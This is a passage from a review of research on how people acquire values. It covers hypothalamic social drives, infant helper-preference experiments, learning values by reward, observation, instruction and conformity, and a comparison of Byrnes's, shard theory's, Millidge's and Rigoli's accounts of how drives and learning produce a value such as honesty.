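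A further circuit turns this into reward or punishment, depending on whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy and how important he seems to her. Roughly:

reward = friend or enemy × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose a friend counts as +1 and an enemy as −1. If her brother's importance is 0.5 and his pleasure is −0.8, the reward is 1 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4, so his pain is unpleasant for her. If an equally important enemy burned his hand, the reward would be +0.4, and she would enjoy his pain.

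*Social drives 1* divides the results into four kinds:

| | They aren't thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick fights with them |

Approval reward seems to require the brain to detect that another person's pleasure is about you. Byrnes thinks this takes almost no additional machinery, because the circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at such moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. If they also look pleased, you learn to want people to be pleased with you. This would explain how a drive in the hypothalamus can lead someone to want the respect of an important scientist without innate knowledge of what a scientist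 is.

Concern for an absent friend also needs explaining, because it doesn't fade. If a man hears that a friend overseas is ill, nothing painful happens to him directly, so by the rule from the tone experiment, the thought of the illness should soon stop bothering him. Byrnes proposes that the predictors feed into the reward function, so the thought itself produces a real punishment each time. This lets people care about things that never affect them. He also suggests that moral principles, such as preventing suffering, seem right to people largely because of sympathy reward.

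Sympathy reward doesn't always make people kind. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can help, but they can also look away, decide that the sufferer is actually fine, or start to see them as an enemy. Byrnes thinks that people do all of these things, and that the pleasure of imagining that others admire their compassion often keeps them from looking away.

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and somewhat less confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He describes the particular circuits for social motives as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus or brainstem the cells for friends and enemies might be. Some experiments show rats helping other rats, and in one they freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. But he points out that a rat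 might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

The theory is also hard to test by observing people. If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, we might expect people with more of one to have more of the other. Byrnes's impression is that they often don't. He explains this by differences in how often each person's circuit fires during eye contact rather than at other times. That may be true, but with this explanation the theory can fit almost any pattern. A better test would be to find the cells that detect faces or voices, trace where they send their signals, and check whether any of the cells they reach respond to another animal's feelings.

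### A need for company

A simpler social drive has much better evidence. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, kept adult female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them with their former cagemates. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together. An hour of company made up for five days of isolation. All six strains of mice behaved this way, but some much more strongly than others.

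Liu and colleagues found cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, that were active when a mouse was alone and became inactive when it had company. Activating these cells with light made ten mice that already had company more sociable. Activating the cells before a reunion also made mice seek more contact afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect. Mice avoided a chamber where the cells were switched on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the cells in eight isolated mice reduced their interest in company.

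This closely resembles hunger, in which AgRP neurons continue to affect feeding after they fall silent. It also fits Turner's exception for the senses, because mice seem to detect company mainly by touch. An earlier version of the work, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, reports that gentle touch activates a second group of cells, which inhibit the isolation cells. Genes can specify that connection without encoding a concept of a companion.

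Wanting company is different from caring how one's companions feel, and Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit. But the mouse experiments show that evolution can build a social need into the hypothalamus. If people have a similar circuit, learned predictors might explain why a phone call can comfort a lonely person who hasn't touched anyone all day, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether babies prefer helpers

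Some psychologists have suggested that people are born with something closer to a moral preference. The best-known evidence comes from a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up the hill, and a third pushed it down. When the babies could then reach for either of the two that had pushed, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

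Critics pointed out that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, so babies might just have liked the character that went with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested the bouncing against a social cue (whether the climber looked towards its goal) and argued that the social cue mattered.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to repeat a related experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated films of the hill scene and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. With so few infants, that result is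 compatible with a true rate from about a third to two thirds.

Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published a much larger test in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and 567 of them provided usable data. About 49% chose the helper. When the characters instead pushed an inanimate object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The helper condition included roughly 300 infants, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with a preference as strong as 75%, at least for this scene and age group.

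Infants might still prefer helpers in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (2026) found that 11-month-olds looked longer at helpers in a scene with a ball. It suggests that this scene may produce a stronger effect than the hill scene. It also suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, because each infant reaches only once. The preference may also develop later than Hamlin and colleagues thought.

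The failure of the hill experiment is also weak evidence against an innate drive behind sympathy. On Byrnes's theory, a baby would first have to understand that the climber wants to reach the top and is upset when it fails, which may take more than a few months of learning. A clear preference for helpers wouldn't have proved that the preference was innate, because by six months a baby has had a lot of help from other people and could have learned to like those who give it.

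## How people take on values from others

By the time children start school, they have firm views on which foods are disgusting, which team to support and whether boys should cry. They seem to have learned most of this from other people, who reward and punish them, set an example, tell them what is good or bad, and form groups they want to fit into.

In *On the origin of the reward function*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2026) says he thinks people gain new ends mainly through conditioned reinforcement and by copying what others want. Suppose a girl's parents praise her when she practises the violin. Playing is a means if she does it only for the praise, but it has become an end if she wants to play even when nobody will ever hear her. Rigoli uses "reward function" for everything a person treats as an end, whether innate or learned, so the term is broader than the rule that makes food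 rewarding to a hungry animal.

### Being rewarded or punished

The girl's playing can gain learned value from her parents' praise, much as a tone gains value from the juice that follows it. But she may still be playing because she expects praise, not because she values playing for its own sake. To tell which, an experimenter has to make the praise worthless to her and see whether she still wants to play.

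Rigoli relies on a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with a drug that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for its own sake.

After Hart and colleagues made rats dislike sugar pellets, the rats lost much of their interest in a cue that had never come directly before food. A cue paired directly with a reward, however, seems to gain a value that can outlast the reward.

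Robert Rescorla played a tone before a visual cue that animals had already learned to associate with food. After he made the food unappealing, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. This suggests that learned values depend less on the original reward the further they are from it. Rescorla measured only the animals' reactions, though, and nobody has checked whether they would work to hear such a tone.

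Punishment can also lead animals and people to value new things for their own sake. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue for an electric shock, and they prefer options that produce a cue for safety. Similarly, pupils whose teacher often shouts may come to value her silence.

A personal value such as tradition is much more abstract than a light or a tone. Rigoli suggests that the brain acquires such values by generalising. A man whose family approves when he attends services, wears traditional clothes and defers to his parents may infer that he values tradition, and start to pursue it in situations where his family never rewarded him. Rigoli says this idea is speculative and researchers still need to test it.

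### Watching others

Seeing someone else's fear is unpleasant in itself, so it can teach an observer to fear a thing that has never hurt them. Susan Mineka and her colleagues studied this in rhesus monkeys because those raised in a laboratory usually don't fear snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an early experiment in which six such monkeys watched their parents react fearfully to snakes. Five soon became afraid too.

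This could simply mean that monkeys learn to fear whatever frightens others. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested this with edited films of two frightened monkeys. The same animal, making the same movements, seemed to be reacting to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Each of 22 laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version over 12 sessions. The researchers then tested whether each monkey would reach over the object to get food.

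Monkeys that had seen the snake version of the film became afraid of toy snakes, but those that had seen the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys became afraid of a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit, so the difference isn't just between animals and plants. The monkeys could also learn about flowers on film, since in an earlier experiment they learned roughly as fast with flowers as with snakes when the pictures signalled food.

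The monkeys weren't afraid of snakes before they saw the film, so their fear wasn't fully innate. Evolution seems to have made some fears much easier to learn than others. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) attributes this bias to an evolved "fear module" centred on the amygdala, which responds automatically to ancient dangers and is hard to control consciously. The film experiments are evidence for the bias, but they can't show that a single module produces it.

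Seeing others stay calm can also protect an observer from learning a fear later. According to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, monkeys that had first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes later learned little or no fear of them from a frightened monkey.

People may need to understand what they are watching to learn fear from it. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, 35 young men each watched a friend get electric shocks after one cue but not after another. All the observers sweated more when their friend got a shock. But when they later saw the cues themselves, only those who had worked out which cue meant a shock reacted more strongly to it than to the safe one.

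### Copying what others want

Rigoli thinks people can also take on a want from someone else without seeing that person enjoy or suffer anything. In what he calls *imitative incentive learning*, an observer works out what another person is trying to get and starts to want it too.

His best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek. Children aged three to five got a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs didn't improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs but couldn't see what they were doing to earn them. Afterwards, getting discs improved the first group's performance on another task.

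Rigoli argues that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake, because nobody had ever paired the discs with anything the children already wanted. But the children may have guessed that the discs could be swapped for something, or wanted them only so as not to be left out. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need a test like the one Parkinson and colleagues used. For instance, they could show the children that the discs can't be swapped for anything and that the others no longer want them.

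Other experiments leave similar doubts. In one, volunteers chose between small sums of money soon and larger sums later, then made the same choices for a partner and learned after each one what the partner preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their own patience had shifted towards the partner's. Rigoli points out that this may not be copying, because the partner's approval may have rewarded them for choosing that way. In another experiment, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it, so the reading seems to have strengthened an existing want rather than created a new one.

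### Being told

In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes that simply believing something is good can give it value at once, before any experience of it, and then make the experience more pleasant. A child who believes a food is good could therefore like the idea of it right away. Conditioning and copying are slower, because the child would first have to taste the food or see someone want it.

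The prediction-error formula helps show why he needs both effects. Suppose a bitter tea is worth 0.2 to a newcomer, and her learning rate is 0.5. If she starts with no opinion, one cup raises the tea's learned value from 0 to 0.1. If her friends' praise raises its learned value to 0.6 before she tries it, but the taste stays the same, that value falls to 0.4 after one cup and 0.3 after two. The praise has a lasting effect only if it also makes the tea taste better.

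There is good evidence that expectations can change how pleasant something feels. People enjoy a wine more when they believe it is expensive, and find clean air unpleasant when they expect it to smell of sweat. Brain scans suggest that expectations change people's experience and not only what they report, because they also change activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

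Carruthers also cites experiments on attitudes to invented groups of people. Telling children that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" changed their attitudes, as measured by an indirect test, whereas repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not. In adults, a single short story about an invented group created an attitude that persisted through many rounds of conditioning in the opposite direction. But a reaction on such a test is much weaker evidence that someone holds a value than a sacrifice for that value would be.

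He thinks this ability evolved because our ancestors lived in tribes of about 1,000 adults who shared tastes and customs, and anyone who didn't share them risked ridicule or exile. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, adds that trusting the group makes sense when the benefits of something are hard to notice, as with a nutritious food that tastes unpleasant at first. He explains moral norms the same way. A child who learns that stealing is forbidden comes to believe that it is bad, which makes stealing feel bad, and other people's disapproval then strengthens the feeling.

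Carruthers calls his argument speculative. Words don't always have much effect. *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling* reports that children given written information still learned to fear something when they later saw it with pictures of frightened faces.

### Going along with a group

Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, suggest that the brain treats disagreeing with a group as a kind of error. Volunteers in a scanner rated how attractive some faces were, then saw what they believed was a group's average rating. When they rated the faces again, their ratings had moved towards the group's.

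When people's ratings differed from those of others, the ventral striatum and part of the cingulate cortex responded in a way that resembled a reward prediction error. The larger the response, the more likely people were to change their rating afterwards. People whose ventral striatum responded more strongly also tended to conform more. On this theory, people expect to agree with others, so disagreement is a little like missing an expected reward, and they adjust their opinion to avoid it next time.

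The change in ratings has the same statistical problem as Brehm's experiment with household appliances, because an unusually low rating will probably rise towards the group's rating the second time, even without the group's influence. In 2015, Rongjun Yu and Li Chen had a few students rate faces twice without showing them any group's opinion, and still found a change that looked like conformity.

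A later experiment avoids much of this problem. In 2011, Klucharev and colleagues used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in volunteers' posterior medial frontal cortex, and these volunteers conformed less than others who didn't receive the treatment. Chance variation in ratings should have affected both groups equally, so this is better evidence that the region contributes to conformity. But a brain response that resembles a prediction error may not be one, because the cingulate cortex also responds to mistakes and conflict unrelated to reward. It is also unclear whether the volunteers came to find the faces more attractive or just used the group's ratings to learn how to use the scale.

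### How to test the two theories

Rigoli doubts that being told what to value is a separate way of learning values. If a father tells his son to keep his room tidy, the boy may do so only to please him. If the boy comes to want a tidy room for its own sake, he may have learned to associate it with approval or copied his father's desire for one. Carruthers can explain much of what looks like copying as inference. When we see someone choose something, we may infer that it is good, and that belief makes us want it.

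Measuring speed can't easily distinguish the two theories, because copying a want might be as fast as forming a belief. A better experiment would separate what a person says is good from what they want. Some volunteers could hear a trusted expert say that an unfamiliar kind of music is excellent, though she has no wish to hear it herself. Others could learn that a man has terrible judgment about music, then watch him eagerly seek out the same kind. Carruthers's theory predicts that the expert will have more influence, while Rigoli's idea of copied wants predicts that the enthusiast will. The volunteers would have to choose in private, so that they couldn't gain anyone's approval, and before hearing the music, so that they couldn't learn from enjoying it.

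### When rewards change across a society

If people learn values from what brings them reward, a change in how a society works should eventually change what its members care about. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, develop this into a theory of how values change over history. In medieval France, for example, a lord could punish a serf who disobeyed. On this theory, serfs who experienced, saw or heard about such punishments would come to value obedience for its own sake.

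When conditions change, the people whose rewards change first should be the first to learn new values. Copying others usually slows this learning, because most people still hold the old values. Rigoli and Lennon expect a period of conflict between people with the new values and people with the old ones. They suggest this happened early in the Industrial Revolution, when some English textile employers began to prize innovation while many people kept to the values of the guilds. Copying could also explain why a taboo survives long after it has stopped benefiting anyone.

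Research on imitation suggests that people prefer to copy those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status. Rigoli and Lennon think that serfs probably copied other serfs, since they saw nobles as a different kind of human. People today may be more willing to copy the rich, because they see the rich as equals who happen to have more money.

The historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, labour was scarce and peasants could bargain for better terms. Rigoli and Lennon cite historians who take the peasants' frequent revolts as evidence that they had come to want freedom. But the peasants may have wanted it all along and revolted only when they had a chance of success. In Rigoli's terms, their beliefs about means would have changed, but not their ends. Surveys could test the theory better by measuring the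 same people's values before a sudden change in the economy or the law and several times afterwards.

### Attachment and norms

Praise and disapproval can teach a child only if the child cares about them. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that this care comes from attachment. In her 2011 book *Braintrust*, she suggests that mammals evolved to feel distress when their young are in danger or out of reach, and comfort when their young are close. In some species, including humans, evolution extended these feelings to mates, relatives and friends.

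Churchland regards attachment and care as the basis for learning local norms. A child who is attached to her family wants to be near them and hates being shut out, so their approval and disapproval affect her strongly. She learns their norms by imitation, by trial and error, and from what they tell her. Norms differ between societies because each has had to solve its own practical problems, such as how to share meat or settle a quarrel. On this view, people don't need innate moral rules. Byrnes's idea of approval reward is a more detailed guess about how part of this basis might work.

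Attachment may well come before norms, and much of the evidence about its biology comes from voles. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with their mates and montane voles generally don't, and the two species have different patterns of brain receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. In 2023, researchers reported that prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still bonded with their mates. Attachment therefore doesn't depend on one chemical, although the difference between the species had for years suggested that oxytocin was essential.

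### Damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy

A few cases of early brain damage suggest that a child can grow up in a caring family and still not learn its norms. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex. One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a car at 15 months old. The other, a 23-year-old man, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months old. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

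Both patients stole, lied and attacked people, and showed little remorse. They had roughly normal intelligence, but punishment and attempts to improve their behaviour had little effect. People who suffer similar damage as adults can also behave irresponsibly, but they usually still know the rules and can reason about moral problems. The two patients reasoned about moral dilemmas like much younger children, mainly by considering how to avoid punishment.

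In 2014, Brad Taber-Thomas and colleagues made the comparison with a larger but still small group of patients, all with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They asked the patients about simple imaginary situations where someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting another person. Patients whose damage occurred before adulthood were more willing than healthy people to approve of the selfish choice, while patients injured as adults rejected it about as often as healthy people did.

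This suggests that the region is especially important for learning norms, and that people who lose it after learning them can still use them to make judgments. They find it harder to act on those norms, which would explain why patients injured as adults can give the right answer in an interview and still treat their families badly. People with early damage may fail to learn norms because they don't feel the usual warning reactions before a bad outcome. Anderson and colleagues found that their two patients lacked these reactions in a gambling task, so scolding may never have made wrongdoing feel bad to them.

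The evidence is limited because such patients are rare and their injuries differ. Doctors are also more likely to notice people whose behaviour causes trouble, so others with similar damage may have grown up normally without anyone studying them. We also can't use these cases to choose between Rigoli's and Carruthers's theories. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is part of the network through which Carruthers thinks beliefs change feelings, and it also contributes to learning from reward. We would therefore expect a child with this damage to have trouble learning norms on either theory.

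## How drives, prediction and learning combine in one person

Suppose a woman promises to sell her old car to a neighbour for £3,000. The day before he comes to collect it, a stranger offers her £3,600. She and the neighbour have signed nothing, and he would believe her if she told him the engine had failed. She turns the stranger down because she cares about being honest. Nobody is born with an idea of honesty, so she must have learned both what it is and to care about it.

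Four theories are meant to explain the whole process, from innate drives to a decision like hers. Three come from people studying how to give AI systems human values: Steven Byrnes, Quintin Pope with Alex Turner, and Beren Millidge. Pope discussed theirs on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety. Francesco Rigoli proposed the fourth. Good evidence supports some of the theories' parts, such as learning from reward, but nobody has tested any of the four as a whole.

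### Judging one thought at a time

Byrnes thinks people decide by having one thought, then another, and keeping the better one. The woman's cortex first produces the thought "I'll take the £3,600", using what she knows about cars, money and her neighbour. Hundreds or thousands of predictors then estimate what the thought will lead to. They work like the one that made a girl's heart race when she heard that Rex had got out. One might predict pleasure from spending the money, and another the discomfort of facing an angry man.

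These predictions go to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate circuits there combine them with information about the body, such as hunger and pain, to form an overall judgment of the thought, which Byrnes calls its *valence*. If the valence is good, the thought stays and begins to guide what she does. If it is bad, her cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as "I'll keep my promise".

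There is some evidence that animals compare options in this way. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found that the rats seemed to imagine first one route and then the other.

On this account, the woman came to care about honesty mainly because she wanted people to think well of her. *Social drives 1* attributes much of people's norm-following to the same innate circuit that produces sympathy and the wish for approval. When she owned up to things as a child, people she admired were pleased with her, which was rewarding. Eventually the thought of being honest became attractive in itself. Byrnes says his own wish to act with integrity began with social drives and the situations he had been in. He now feels some pull to do so even when he is sure nobody will catch him, though it is not always strong enough to make him act.

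In an article by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer similarly describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts that make others value them. His colleague Leda Cosmides adds that people can't just find out afterwards what brings approval but need to predict it, as the woman does when she imagines what her neighbour would think.

The woman's desire for money and her desire to be honest both get their force from innate drives, so Byrnes rejects the idea that one is a primitive urge and the other is her true self. He says the same about someone on hunger strike for freedom. He does think the two sides are unequally matched, though. To text her neighbour and confirm the sale before she can change her mind, the woman has to think about herself and what she might do later. People strongly associate such thoughts with how they look to others, so pride tends to support whichever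 plan they would be proud of.

The innate circuits keep their influence throughout life. Byrnes uses this to explain why salt-deprived rats suddenly approached a lever they had always avoided. The rats' learned estimate of the lever was still negative, but another predictor signalled that salt was coming, and the innate circuits overrode the estimate. Similarly, the woman's honesty could weaken if the people she respects began to admire dishonest dealing, or if her innate circuits changed.

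A reader of *Social drives 2*, in which Byrnes applies the theory to social norms, objected that the theory does better at explaining why people are honest than why they punish liars. Punishing a liar wins approval only if others already want liars punished, so it is unclear how the practice begins. A possible answer within the theory is that someone who has lost money to a liar may come to see him as an enemy, and the same circuit would then make the liar's suffering rewarding. But that explains less well why people punish liars who have never harmed them.

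In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the common view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for dealing with rules, and argues that a cultural explanation of norms fits the evidence better. Her argument applies less to Byrnes's theory, because the circuit he proposes doesn't deal with rules. It makes other people's approval rewarding, and the woman has to learn from them that they approve of honesty.

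### Many influences that bargain

In Pope and Turner's shard theory, reward mainly strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, making them more likely to return in similar situations, whereas Byrnes holds that innate circuits judge each thought as it comes up.

*Shard Theory*, an overview written with feedback from Pope and Turner, illustrates this with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers an innate reward, and the brain might then strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but not before then. This crude rule also strengthens useless activity, such as a random twitch. Over time, though, reaching for round red things is strengthened more than twitching, because it often leads to more lollipops and twitching seldom does.

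The result is many *shards*, learned influences on behaviour that particular situations activate. If the woman's father hugged her when she admitted breaking a cup, the hug strengthened the thought of owning up, and perhaps the thought of going to find him. Years of such events might leave her with one shard for being honest with people she knows, another for avoiding arguments and another for making money.

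The thought of her neighbour activates the first two shards, and the stranger's offer activates the third. Pope and Turner compare the process that follows to bidding, in which each active shard favours plans that would have served it in the past. If both buyers had been strangers on a website, her honesty shard might barely have been active, and she might have taken the higher price without feeling she had gone against her values.

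Shards can also influence which situations a person gets into. In the overview's example, someone turns down a top law school because they dislike their own egotism and expect the school to make it worse. The woman might refuse a job selling used cars for a similar reason. Similarly, the overview says most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would be extremely rewarding, because they foresee that a strong desire for it would crowd out everything else they care about now.

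The theory also suggests how several shards could give rise to one principle. A rule of keeping promises, for example, may suit the woman's wish for her neighbour's trust, her dislike of rows and her hope of selling him something else one day. The rule may not guide her in a case that none of these shards covers, such as a promise she made under threat. The overview compares this to the way philosophers test a moral theory against their intuitions about particular cases.

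Shard theory holds that the innate part is a set of simple reward circuits, partly because Turner doubts that genes can access learned concepts. The rest comes from experience, and the woman's honesty would change if different thoughts began to lead to reward in the situations where she is now honest.

The overview itself raises what may be the most serious problem. People get better with age at working out which of their actions were mistakes. At 40, the woman may suddenly realise that a lie she told at 20 ended a friendship, and become more honest as a result. No reward or punishment arrives at that moment, and a rule that reaches back 30 seconds can't affect what she was thinking 20 years ago. The overview suggests that shards may influence which memories the brain revisits as it learns to predict, but it says that this explanation is incomplete and that the theory will probably turn out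 to be wrong. Byrnes's account explains the change better, because the memory of the lie is itself a thought that innate circuits can evaluate. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller separately objects that shard theory neglects inherited differences between people.

### Concepts learned from a culture

Millidge observes that innate rewards guide a hungry person clearly but a comfortable one much less. Someone with enough food and a home still has to decide how to spend the day. Millidge thinks people decide by asking what they *should* do, and that the answer comes mostly from their culture.

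The woman has heard the word "honest" thousands of times, usually near words such as "decent" and seldom near "selfish". Her cortex learned these patterns by predicting what people would say next, so she can tell which actions others will call honest before she has any particular wish to be honest. Words such as "good" are already linked to reward, and some of their appeal spreads to closely related concepts, including honesty. Praise for being honest adds to that appeal.

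Millidge thinks political opinions come in bundles for the same reason. Someone who supports one policy and constantly hears it mentioned with another may come to support the other too, even if the two have no logical connection.

When the stranger makes his offer, the woman can ask herself what an honest person would do, and her cortex predicts the answer without her having to work out the consequences. Millidge adds that the cortex can create something close to new rewards. People don't run from a photograph of a snake, so the cortex must be able to correct a cruder fear response from subcortical regions. Millidge suggests that it can use the same connections to reward her for living up to her idea of honesty, which gradually makes honesty a habit.

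In Millidge's account, no single part of the brain settles conflicts. Urgent bodily needs tend to take priority, habits sometimes take over, and otherwise she follows the plan that best fits her idea of what she should do. If she needed the £600 to avoid losing her home, he would expect her to be less honest. He also thinks the brain doesn't store a fixed list of values, so a book, an argument or a new group of friends could change hers by changing what she associates with honesty.

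Hunger strikers are hard to fit into this account, since they hold on to an abstract value despite their hunger. Millidge could say that their cortex creates rewards strong enough to compete with hunger, but that would mean such values don't get their power from comfort.

One of Byrnes's two objections to Millidge's theory is that words can't be so important, because some people struggle to put their values into words, and we may value only one of a word's two meanings. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which mostly match the words people have for them. This makes his theory more plausible, but also less distinctive, since all four theories need abstract concepts.

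Byrnes also objects that a comfortable person still wants status and approval, a desire he considers as innate as the desire for food. Millidge agrees that gaining status is directly rewarding, but notes that people gain it by living up to what those around them value. The same drive can therefore lead to very different behaviour in different societies.

Someone can understand honesty well and not care about it, which remains a difficulty for Millidge's theory. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but understand the world and themselves. He relies partly on a couple of people he has known, which isn't much evidence. Millidge could also reply that these people learned the concept of honesty but never connected it with reward. This is reasonable, but it gives innate social drives a larger role than they first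 seem to have in his theory.

### A rule that works in most of life

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) arranges values in three levels. *Basic values* are experiences that are good or bad by nature, such as food, pain, social esteem and the sight of someone else suffering. *Contextual values* are things that lead to basic values in a specific situation, such as keeping a particular promise to a neighbour. *Ultimate values* are general rules or goals that lead to good experiences across many situations. Rigoli's examples include the rules "be honest" and "do not lie" and the goal "get a PhD".

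He proposes that the brain chooses an ultimate value by, in effect, finding the rule that would best explain a life full of good experiences. In an example with invented numbers, the woman has only two rules to choose from and starts with no preference between them.

| Situation | Share of her life | Chance of a good experience if she is honest | Chance if she goes for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
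| With friends and family | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| At work | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Selling things | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Honesty leads to a good experience with an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.74, while money does so with a probability of 0.49. The brain compares the two by dividing each by their sum. Honesty gets a probability of about 0.6, so it becomes her ultimate value.

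She then puts honesty first everywhere, even when she sells her car, where putting money first would usually work out better. Rigoli suggests that people have ultimate values because a rule that works in most situations saves the effort of judging each one separately, which makes up for the occasional loss. She isn't aware of this trade-off and simply feels that honesty matters.

The same model separates how strongly someone pursues a value from how happy it makes them. People pursue a rule with more energy if it clearly beats the alternatives, but their mood depends on how often it leads to good experiences. Rigoli's example is a religious believer who thinks that the purpose of life is to suffer for their sins and expects to go to hell for seeking pleasure. Suppose suffering leads to a good experience with a probability of 0.2, and pleasure with a probability of only 0.02. Scaled to add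 up to 1, these become 0.91 for suffering and 0.09 for pleasure. The believer will therefore be very committed to suffering but rather miserable, because even suffering seldom leads to a good experience.

Rigoli explains temptation by adding cues, which, when strong, make one kind of situation dominate the calculation. If the sight of the stranger's cash raised the weight of selling from 0.2 to 0.8 and reduced the others to 0.1 each, honesty would score 0.48 and money 0.73, and the woman would break her promise. Once the cash was out of sight, she would value honesty again and perhaps regret breaking it.

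A lasting change in her life could also reverse the result. If she took a job that had her spending 70% of her time selling, 20% with friends and family, and 10% on other work, money would win, 0.68 to 0.53. But Rigoli leaves open whether people keep learning such things throughout life or mainly in childhood and adolescence.

The model's main weakness, which Rigoli points out himself, is that it selects a single ultimate value, whereas people seem to have several. He suggests that all of them might count in proportion to their probabilities, so that the woman would be guided about 60% by honesty and 40% by money. That is more realistic, but she would then have to weigh the two whenever they conflicted, which an ultimate value was supposed to make unnecessary. The model also treats every experience as either a reward or a punishment, so it can't distinguish a woman who is honest to win approval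 from one who can't bear to let her neighbour down.

### Where they mean different things by "values"

Some of the disagreement between Byrnes, Pope and Turner, and Millidge is about what "value" means. Byrnes mostly tries to explain *desires*, including both wanting lunch and wanting justice. In Pope and Turner's shard theory, a value is any learned influence on decisions, so a child's liking for juice counts. Millidge mainly means abstract ideals, such as honesty, that people talk about and judge each other by, so he doesn't count a taste for juice.

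Byrnes can therefore say that the woman's honesty comes from innate drives, and Millidge can say that it comes from her culture, without contradicting each other. Byrnes is explaining why anything matters to her at all, while Millidge is explaining why she values honesty rather than, say, avenging insults to her family. Pope and Turner could accept both explanations and add that what she calls honesty is several influences that happen to favor the same decision about the car.

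Researchers still disagree about what sustains a value once a person has it. Byrnes thinks that for a value such as honesty to last, innate circuits must keep rewarding the thought of it. Pope and Turner think that past rewards have already largely established the value, so it can continue with much less support. Millidge thinks that the cortex can partly sustain a value by rewarding itself.

### What would tell them apart

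The theories make different predictions about what would happen if honesty stopped bringing the woman any reward.

| Theory | If honesty stops paying | How honest she is in different situations |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | It lasts while she still enjoys imagining the approval of people she respects | Most honest when she thinks about how she would look to them |
| Shard theory | It weakens in the situations where it now goes badly, but not elsewhere | Honest in some and not in others, unless her shards have settled on a rule |
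| Millidge | It lasts while the people around her still speak well of it | Honest wherever she thinks of honesty, but less so when she is in need |
| Rigoli | It survives some losses, then gives way everywhere if another rule does better overall | Much the same everywhere, except when a cue is strong |

Researchers could follow people who start jobs in which honesty costs them money. They would need to measure honesty at work and at home, before the job starts and several times afterwards, using tasks in which people believed their cheating could not be detected. If people became less honest only at work, that would favour shard theory. If they stayed honest in both places for a time and then changed in both, that would favour Rigoli's account.

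Byrnes's and Millidge's theories would be harder to tell apart, because the people whose respect we want are usually the people we listen to. Researchers could look for new employees who constantly hear colleagues praise sharp dealing but have no wish to impress them. The talk alone should have some effect if Millidge is right, but little if Byrnes is. But Millidge also says that people give less weight to what they hear from people they feel no affinity with, so a small effect wouldn't count strongly against his theory.

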